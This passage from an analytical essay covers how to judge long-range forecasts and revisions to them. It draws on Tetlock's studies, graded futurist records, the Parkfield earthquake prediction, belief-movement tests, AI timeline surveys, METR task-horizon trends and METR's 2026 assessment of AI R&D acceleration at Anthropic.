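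Tetlock and colleagues also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. They estimated that nuclear specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after a century, while border forecasters would lose their advantage just after 50 years. A constant 50% is easy to beat when events are rare. If 12% of events happen, it scores 0.25 and a constant 12% scores about 0.11, so a forecaster could beat the first and still have no skill.

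### Two views of past futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, examined whether thoughtful people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. The consultancy Arb Research graded predictions for him by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. It used only their non-fiction, since people remember them for their stories, not for being right. Among predictions at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. On the predictions graders considered difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein 1 of 17.

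Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Heinlein's bad and the overall record fine. He says futurists were often overconfident, but many could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right.

The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher conclusion after grading people from Wikipedia's list of futurists. Most of them were too vague to score or had made too few predictions that had come due. Luu rated Patrick Dixon 10% accurate, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers often cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu got 7% by grading the list of predictions offered in support of that figure.

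Luu thinks Karnofsky repeatedly scores predictions too generously. Luu argues that a near miss is still a miss, and that some of the predictions Arb marked as right only claimed that something "may well" happen. Counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong, which is stricter than Luu proposes, lowers Asimov's success rate to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%. Luu also objects to Karnofsky's use of a volunteer assessment of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12% of the volunteers' individual ratings were "true", but when Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of 105 were true.

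Luu is right about the grading, and Karnofsky's figures are best read as upper estimates. But a low hit rate doesn't show a lack of skill. If informed people in 1964 would have given each of Asimov's difficult predictions a 10% chance, getting even a third of them right would be remarkable. Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark and relies on a judgment of how hard the predictions look. Luu's strict percentages also lack a benchmark.

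A perfect record can also be uninformative. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu wrote, mostly by taking the safe side against people with unrealistic opinions. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until the change is very likely. Luu found better long-range judgment among people who knew their subject deeply, such as Microsoft's leaders in the early 1990s. However, Luu chose these people from memory and may have picked ones already known to have been right.

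### From calibration at one year to calibration at ten

Good calibration at one year is some evidence that a forecaster's "80%" can be taken literally. A forecaster who is badly overconfident at one year, despite regular feedback, will probably be overconfident at ten years, where feedback is rare. A poor short-run record is therefore a stronger reason to distrust a long-horizon forecast than a good record is to trust it.

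Judging long-run calibration from short-run results is difficult partly because small errors compound. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening each year, and the true chance is 3%. Reliably detecting that two-point gap at one year would take several hundred independent questions. Over ten years, a constant 5% a year gives a 40% chance that the event happens at least once, while 3% gives 26%. The forecaster would look well calibrated at one year but be 14 points too high at ten.

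Forecasters may also fail to compound their own estimates over longer periods. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening within five years gave it a lower chance within 10 and 25 years than a constant risk would imply. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a risk can fall over time, but a sound short-run probability doesn't guarantee a consistent long-run one.

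Skill can disappear even if calibration holds up. The border forecasters did as well against the baseline at ten years as at five, so a reader could not have foreseen the drop at 25 years from their first-decade record. The nuclear specialists' early advantage lasted, perhaps because building a bomb takes a known series of steps, whereas borders change for many different reasons. This explanation is tentative because both results rest on so few events.

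The 1997 group also forecast the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear specialists put the risk at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, and the generalists put it at 13% and 18%. No such use occurred, so the specialists have the better record. But the two groups' average forecasts for the full century were 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had been more accurate would barely help a reader estimate the risk by 2097. If there had been a nuclear attack between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have had the worse score because they had thought it less likely.

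A one-year record is most useful when the ten-year forecast comes from the same model and concerns the same kind of question. Results at two and five years help more, because they show how quickly skill declines. Without them, a reader should move the ten-year probability some way toward the base rate. For example, if a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster's one-year calibration holds at ten years, and would otherwise expect such events to happen 20% of the time, they should treat a ten-year forecast of 80% as about 50%.

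## "Right but late": when a slipping date is reasonable

Forecasters whose dates pass without the event often say they were wrong only about the timing. Philip Tetlock met this defence repeatedly in the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that Tetlock asked a range of experts to predict future events and followed the outcomes for almost 20 years.

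Before the outcome was known, Tetlock asked some of the experts how confident they were in their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. Those answers determine how much an expert's confidence should change once the outcome is known. Experts whose predictions came true were fairly willing to become more confident, but those whose predictions failed lowered their confidence much less than their own answers required. The "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, were the most reluctant to lower theirs. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists "off on timing" among their defences, along with "close call" and "bad luck".

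The defence is sometimes correct. Someone can understand the pressures building up in a country without knowing what will set off a revolution, and people who expected the world to go on warming after 1998 were right to keep that view through the years of slow warming. But if the timing is so uncertain that a ten-year delay is little evidence against a forecast, a forecaster whose event arrives on schedule was partly lucky.

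A forecast can also be wrong even if the event eventually happens. In 1985 a US government panel approved a prediction by Bakun and Lindh for the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, California. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, they were 95% confident that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6 would strike before 1993. Earlier ones had struck in 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, about 21 years apart on average. The next came in 2004. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, still count the prediction as a failure, because the earthquake also differed in character from the one predicted and could be expected under a simple null hypothesis.

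A rough calculation supports them. If such earthquakes strike at random at their average rate since 1881, the chance of none before 1993 was about 69%. The forecast had put that chance at 5%, so the quiet years were about 14 times as likely under the random model as under the forecast. The random model also gave a 59% chance of at least one earthquake by 2004, so the eventual earthquake did little to make the forecast more credible.

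### How far waiting alone should move a date

Suppose that at the start of 2025 three forecasters all give the start of 2035 as their median date for some event.

The first forecaster thinks the event has the same chance of happening every year. A median wait of ten years implies a yearly chance of 6.7%. If nothing has happened by 2030, the yearly chance is still 6.7% and the median wait is still ten years, so the median date is now 2040. That date slips by a year for every year the event doesn't happen, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

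The second has a sharply peaked forecast, a normal distribution centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of three years. To update it, we discard the probability assigned to dates that have already passed and take the date that splits the rest in half as the new median. By the start of 2030 we have discarded only about 5% of the probability, so the median moves only to March 2035.

The third forecaster thinks the yearly chance is constant but doesn't know what it is, so each uneventful year is evidence that it is low. If their beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1 a year, the probability of no event after *w* years is 10/(10 + *w*). This is a form of Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, so very long waits keep a substantial probability. After five years the probability is 10/15. It falls to half of that, 10/30, when *w* is 20, so the median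 date has moved to 2045 and the median remaining wait has grown from ten years to fifteen.

| No event by the start of | Constant yearly chance | Sharply peaked | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| 2030 | 2040 | March 2035 | 2045 |
| 2035 | 2045 | January 2037 | 2055 |
| 2040 | 2050 | December 2040 | 2065 |

Each forecaster could have written out their column in 2025, because the original distribution determines how far the median should slip if time passes without the event. If, in 2035, the second forecaster announces a new median of 2045, something besides the passage of time must have changed, and readers should ask what it was.

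A date can also slip by the amount its model allows while the model is failing. In 2040 the second forecaster still expects the event within a year, but their original forecast gave only a 5% chance of waiting this long, compared with 35% for the constant-chance forecast and 40% for the heavy-tailed one. Because the wait was at least seven times as likely under either alternative, the second forecaster should abandon the peaked distribution instead of predicting the event for next year.

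A forecaster can avoid this trouble by being vague. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that the field's remaining problems would take "five to 500 years", a range so wide that hardly any delay could prove him wrong.

### Waiting and slow progress

Forecasters also push dates back when interim indicators fall short of expectations. In the made-up industry from the first section, the slow growth of the first two years justified a later date. Output also hadn't reached 1,024 times its starting level by 2027, but that wasn't evidence for a later date, because nobody had expected it to by then. A coup may give no such early signs, and then most of the available evidence is the time that has passed without one.

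When the milestone is a high value of the indicator, a forecaster shouldn't add one delay for the indicator's current value and another because the milestone hasn't arrived. If output is 2.56, it clearly hasn't reached 1,024, so the second fact adds no information.

The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts show why the distinction matters. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes Good's 1959 guess that a useful artificial brain, if it came within a century, would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would be driving an explosive development of science by 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

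The descriptions differ somewhat, but the date moved back about 16 years in eight years, as fast as in the heavy-tailed column. Under the 1959 forecast, the passage of time alone can't justify that shift, because the forecast's range had not yet begun in 1970. Good must have been reacting to slow progress or to a new view of how hard the problem was. Either reaction could have been reasonable, but both mean that the earlier account was mistaken, not just unlucky.

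A forecaster who moves a date later because indicators are slow should also be willing to move it earlier when they speed up, as the AI Futures Project did in 2026 after a year of delays.

### Revisions that nobody should be able to predict

A date that slips every year looks like an error the forecaster should have foreseen. The earlier rule that nobody should expect new data to lower their confidence on average applies to expected dates too, so a rational forecaster should not expect to move the date in either direction on average. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and calls it the "Martingale property", after the mathematical term for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value.

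The constant-chance forecaster doesn't break the rule. The average wait under that forecast is 14.4 years, longer than the median because a few waits are very long. There is a 93.3% chance that the coming year passes quietly and the expected date moves one year later. There is a 6.7% chance that the event happens and the expected date jumps about 13.9 years earlier. Weighted by their probabilities, both changes come to 0.93 years, so they cancel. (The rule applies to averages and probabilities. A median can drift predictably.)

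Anyone who looks only at events that haven't happened yet will find that their expected dates have slipped. To tell whether a forecaster is too optimistic, one has to include the events that have happened. If the expected dates still slip on average, over many independent questions, the forecaster should add that delay to new forecasts.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a second test for the size of revisions. They measure the uncertainty of a probability *p* as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

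Their example is someone estimating the chance that two coin tosses both give heads. The estimate starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Tails on the first toss takes it to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. Heads takes it to 50%, which is also a movement of 0.0625, and the second toss then adds 0.5², or 0.25. The total movement is therefore 0.0625 half the time and 0.3125 the other half, which averages 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

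Now suppose a forecaster's yearly probabilities for a milestone by 2035 are 50%, 70%, 40%, 70%, 40% and 50%. The squared revisions add up to 0.32, but the uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end. The forecaster has changed their mind a good deal and seems to have learned nothing. Such excess movement suggests overreacting to news, or forgetting older evidence when new evidence arrives. Too little movement suggests underreacting, or sticking to a first opinion.

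One sequence like this proves little, so the test needs many questions. According to Augenblick and Rabin, a rational forecaster who starts at 50% could exceed a total movement of about 2.07 up to 5% of the time, though they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. They ran the test on nearly 300 geopolitical questions that more than 3,000 people had answered between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. But in a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were almost equal once they had removed changes that looked like trading noise.

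Noise counts as movement. If a forecaster's stated probability varies randomly around their real belief with a standard deviation of 5 points, each revision adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to the movement. Fifty revisions add 0.25, which is as much as a forecast starting at 50% should move in total.

This test is bad at catching a date that keeps slipping. A probability that slides from 50% to zero in ten equal steps has a movement of only 0.025, a tenth of the expected average. But honest forecasters produce such slides whenever a deadline approaches and nothing happens, and their large jumps when an event does happen bring the average back up. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single quiet sequence can show that a forecaster is irrational, and they note that other tests are better at finding drift towards one outcome. Averaging the signed revisions is a more direct way to look for it.

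The same principle holds for expected dates, with variance in place of *p*(1 − *p*). The sharply peaked forecast above has a variance of nine square years, so its squared revisions should add up to about nine over its life. Nine one-year changes would do this, as would a single three-year change. The constant-chance forecast has a variance of about 208, most of which comes from the final jump when the event happens. If nobody knows the variance, no sequence of dates can be ruled out as too volatile to be rational, so a forecaster who publishes only a single year can't fail the test.

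People may revise long-range forecasts too much, because most news is only weak evidence about a distant date. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) had 500 people update on evidence of varying strength. Participants treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was, and underreacted to strong evidence. Prices of sports bets and stock-index options showed a similar pattern, moving too much early on and too little near the end. These contracts ran for months at most, so we can only guess whether the pattern extends to ten-year forecasts.

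Asking a panel the same question repeatedly can reveal predictable revisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. The experts' average expectation rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Among individual panelists, 15% raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. All of them had seen the same nine months of news, so the rise in both averages is little more than one observation. If the averages kept rising over several more rounds, panelists could predict the next increase and should raise their answers immediately.

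### New facts or only excuses

Lakatos's standard for revised theories helps in judging the reasons people give for a delay. He described a research programme as a core that its supporters refuse to give up, surrounded by assumptions they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjusted theory makes successful new predictions, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures afterwards.

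One of Lakatos's examples of success was the return of a comet that Edmond Halley had used Newton's theory to predict for around the end of 1758. Shortly before it appeared, Alexis Clairaut calculated that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would make this orbit about 20 months longer than the last, and that the comet would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It passed in March. Clairaut had used the same theory to explain the delay and had committed to a new date with a narrow margin. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially advanced society. The revolution came in Russia instead, and Marxists explained why only afterwards.

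In the made-up industry, a forecaster might say that output grew slowly because one component was scarce. If so, order books should be long now, and growth should exceed the old trend when new component factories open. Anyone can check both well before 2035. The explanation "adoption is taking longer than we thought" implies only a later date.

Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a degenerating research programme, and he accepted that one might recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, nobody can use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. His objection seems right if the only options are to keep a programme or drop it. A reader of forecasts can instead lower their confidence after each miss, using its likelihood ratio, and raise it again if the new predictions succeed.

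### Was AI always twenty years away?

Critics often complain that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 dated predictions and found that 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones. A popular explanation is that twenty years is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career.

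Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts using a spreadsheet column they had misread. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reports that the column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not who they were. Several researchers, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. When Armstrong sorted the predictions properly, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The predictions still show some preference for that range, but the data are sparse.

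AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a different problem with the comparison to failed predictions, which is that short predictions fail first. If people had always made a mixture of ten-, twenty- and thirty-year predictions, the ten-year ones would be overrepresented among the known failures. So if the whole collection looks like the failures, later predictions must have differed from earlier ones.

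More direct comparisons give the complaint some support. In a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions, AI Impacts found that people before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, and the six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the predictions come from the first AI scientists, one circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Only three date from between 1971 and 1992, so the dataset is weak evidence for "always". People who volunteer predictions also tend to give early dates. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* estimates that surveys of similar groups give dates roughly a decade later.

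The earliest known survey contradicts the complaint. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said longer. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) notes that the median answer, fifty years, was further off than in almost every later survey. Even so, the 59% who expected it by 2022 were wrong.

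Even a forecaster who really had said "twenty years" every year might have been reasonable, since the median wait stays the same when the yearly chance is constant. A median of twenty years means a chance of 3.4% a year. At that rate, the probability of sixty years without the event is one in eight, so the result is poor but not remarkable. Being certain of the rate is harder to defend. A forecaster who was unsure of it should have predicted longer waits as the years passed without the event, unless progress gave them a reason not to.

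Recent surveys don't fit the complaint either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the dates by which AI researchers saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. Waiting alone would have pushed the date later, so the researchers must have been responding to progress. Sarma and colleagues describe a consistent shift towards earlier dates, but the oldest survey they cite put the 50% point around midcentury, earlier than the 2016 one did. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is again 24 years away, but the experts and the definition were different, so the two results don't show a date slipping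 one year per year.

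## AI task horizons: noise, a faster trend or the wrong measure

Many forecasters extrapolate METR's task horizon because they can check their curves against readings from new AI models every few months, whereas they would have to wait decades to check the dates that AI researchers give in surveys. When a reading misses the curve, the cause may be noise in the measurement or a change in the underlying trend. Critics add that task horizons may never have been a good measure of how useful AI is.

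### How METR measures a task horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It uses software and research tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a function or training a classifier. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which has 228 tasks. METR timed software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid human times and used an expert's figure instead.

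Each AI model then attempts the tasks several times. METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(task length)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *α* reflects the model's ability, and *β* is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% task horizon is the task length at which *p* is 50%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% task horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two horizons are about 3.4 doublings apart, and the odds of success fall from 4:1 at the shorter one to 1:1 at the longer, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third.

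The 4 hours 49 minutes is human working time, and AI usually finishes much faster. Even at a model's 50% task horizon, its chance of success can vary between tasks of the same length. Nguyen and Fithian grouped repeated attempts by AI model and task, and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. A standard version of METR's curve, with attempts treated as independent, predicted about 60%. Like correlated misses, repeated attempts therefore provide less information than the same number of independent ones would.

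### Why single readings are so uncertain

METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's task horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top is 11 times the bottom, or 3.5 doublings. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of its data and refitting the curve. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote in a note for METR that he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

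The intervals around task-horizon estimates used to extend about a factor of two in each direction, but they widened as AI models began to solve the hardest tasks. The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported. A statistician who works with METR estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them. They also recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an expert estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

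The choice of success rate can also change the apparent trend. On LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Opus 4.5, released three months later, had a horizon more than twice as long at 50% but only two minutes longer at 80%. Kwa warns against treating the 50% and 80% figures as independent measurements. The curve fitted to the results has only two parameters, so doing better on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% figure, even if the AI has become no worse at short tasks.

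Such errors affect the long-run slope much less. Kwa points out that it hardly matters whether the task horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from only GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, the average doubling time is about 5.4 months with the half-second figure and 6.5 months with the three-second figure. A line fitted to all the models would change less.

An error that affects only long tasks is more serious, because the horizon estimates for recent models depend most on those tasks. Suppose the true task horizon doubled twice in a year, but METR's experts had overestimated how long the longest tasks take by a factor of two. The task horizon would appear to double three times, or every four months instead of every six. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

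### From seven months to four

The seven-month doubling time comes from METR's 2025 paper, which covered 2019 to 2025. The paper noted that the doubling time might have shortened to about four months in 2024, but based this on only six models. By August 2025, a speed-up looked more likely but still modest. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

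In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. It then estimated a doubling time of about four months for models released since 2024, and about three months for 2025 models alone. METR (2026) said the new tasks had slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, so some of the apparent speed-up could have come from the change in tasks. The faster rate nevertheless became the one usually cited. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) even describes METR's original chart as showing a doubling every four months.

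While it was unclear whether the trend had sped up, a forecaster could assume a growth rate between the slower and faster ones. From Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a year of doubling every seven months leads to about 16 hours, and a year of doubling every four months leads to about 39. Those figures are close to the 20th and 80th percentiles of Cotra's January 2026 forecast for the end of that year. Averaging the two growth rates gives almost exactly the forecast's median of 24 hours.

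At that averaged rate, the task horizon would have reached about nine hours by April 2026. METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours in February, and Marcus reports in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that its estimate for Claude Mythos that spring was 16 hours. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been too low.

Averaging two rates that seem equally likely can give a sensible median, but it can mislead a forecaster who then treats the average as the underlying model. If there was a structural break in 2024, data from earlier years is of little use for estimating the current drift, and an average that includes it will keep producing forecasts that are too low, whereas if there was no break, the average will be too high. It is better to keep both models and change their weights as readings arrive.

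One high reading shouldn't change those weights much. By April, a seven-month doubling time implied a task horizon of about 7.5 hours, and a four-month doubling time implied about 10.5. If the noise is as large as Opus 4.5's interval suggests, a reading of 16 hours favours the faster rate by less than 2 to 1. Lee wrote in April 2026 that nobody could yet tell whether the latest acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

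### Detecting an acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested for a break in the trend with much broader data in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI. They put 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, where a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They then fitted two joined straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, with the data determining where the lines met. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was more than twice the earlier one.

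They first tried the method on synthetic data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, it detected the change within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when they increased the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level.

But when Ho and colleagues ran the method on synthetic data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. So even if the method never missed a real doubling of the pace, it would be only about 2.6 times as likely to report an acceleration when the pace had doubled as when it had stayed steady. They therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

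In the real data, the best-fitting break was in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after it. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the paper's threshold of two. The shortfall hardly matters, because the threshold is only a round number and the estimate is uncertain.

Epoch AI's result is more persuasive alongside METR's, because METR's doubling time fell from seven months to four, a speed-up of 1.75 times. Many of Epoch AI's benchmarks don't depend on how long people take to complete software tasks, so errors in METR's figures for those times can't easily explain both results. The two results are not fully independent, though, because both depend on many of the same AI models.

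Such a change would take longer to detect from METR's chart alone. When METR's intervals extended a factor of two in each direction, the gap between the seven-month and four-month trends would have taken nine or ten months to reach two standard errors of a single reading. With an interval as wide as Opus 4.5's, it would take nearly 17 months. Combining readings from several models would shorten the wait, but not in proportion to the number of models, because they attempt the same tasks.

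### Exponential or faster

The trend may also be getting steadily steeper. Todd gives a common argument for this in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Once AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks lasting several weeks, it should be able to do tasks lasting several months too. Each further doubling would then be easier than the last.

The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results. One was a plain exponential. On a logarithmic scale, two others, a quadratic and a power law, bent upwards, and the fourth, a saturating curve, levelled off. All four fitted about equally well. The table gives the average predicted dates, with 95% intervals, at which three of the curves reach two task horizons.

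| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

The exponential and quadratic curves predict dates ten months apart for a one-month task horizon and more than two and a half years apart for a 125-year horizon. The saturating curve almost never reaches either level. The intervals for the one-month date overlap so much that knowing when AI reaches that horizon might not settle which curve is right. These intervals are also too narrow, because the reanalysis treated the human times as exact.

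Kwa replied that data going back to 2019 would probably rule out some of the curves. A refit with all the models still didn't distinguish between the curves, though the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The reanalysis didn't test a straight line that bends once, so it can't show whether the speed-up was a single break or part of a continuing acceleration.

Long-horizon forecasts depend heavily on the answer. Kwa notes that changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

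Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, questioned whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal progress. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship from the data instead and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on held-out tasks better than a standard version of METR's on all 12 measures they used.

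The flat stretch doesn't seem to explain away the speed-up, even though the best models passed through much of that range in 2023 and 2024. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, the points nearly coincided with METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but their result is a stronger objection to extrapolating it, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with length beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. The task horizon would jump without much progress in ability if there were another flat stretch, and would stall if difficulty rose steeply.

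### METR's review of Anthropic

METR stopped adding models to its old chart after Claude Mythos in May 2026. The strongest recent evidence of another speed-up comes from a different measure, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR reported on it in November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after about 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data and staff.

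METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for more uncertainty than that interval, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That earlier period began at about the time of the break Epoch AI found, so this would be a second speed-up. If the index and the task horizon kept their old relationship, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two.

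The result depends partly on models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times that excluded these newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. A single jump would matter less for a long-horizon forecast than a change in drift.

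METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this share very uncertain. If the estimate is right, better AI is helping to produce better AI, and the pace could increase again.

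In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam says much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with the leaders. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. This only partly contradicts METR, since training compute is just one of those inputs.

METR also acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison, and that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The index could also understate future progress if AI automates more of the research. In informal polls, Anthropic staff thought the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and faster individuals don't speed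 up a whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help others go faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. It helps that METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and that, according to thezvi, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

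### Benchmarks and real research

Even a perfectly measured task horizon might not reveal much about useful work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people it timed was too small and unrepresentative. The tasks don't involve other people, rarely require careful use of limited resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar. Kwa agrees that some jobs aren't worth automating unless AI succeeds more than 98% of the time, and says that measuring a 99% task horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

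Newer tests support part of this criticism. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when AI models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met its standard for an employee, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

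Naam tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. OpenAI and Google have published AI success rates on internal research tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates from these figures that the 80% task horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's chart using capability scores gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

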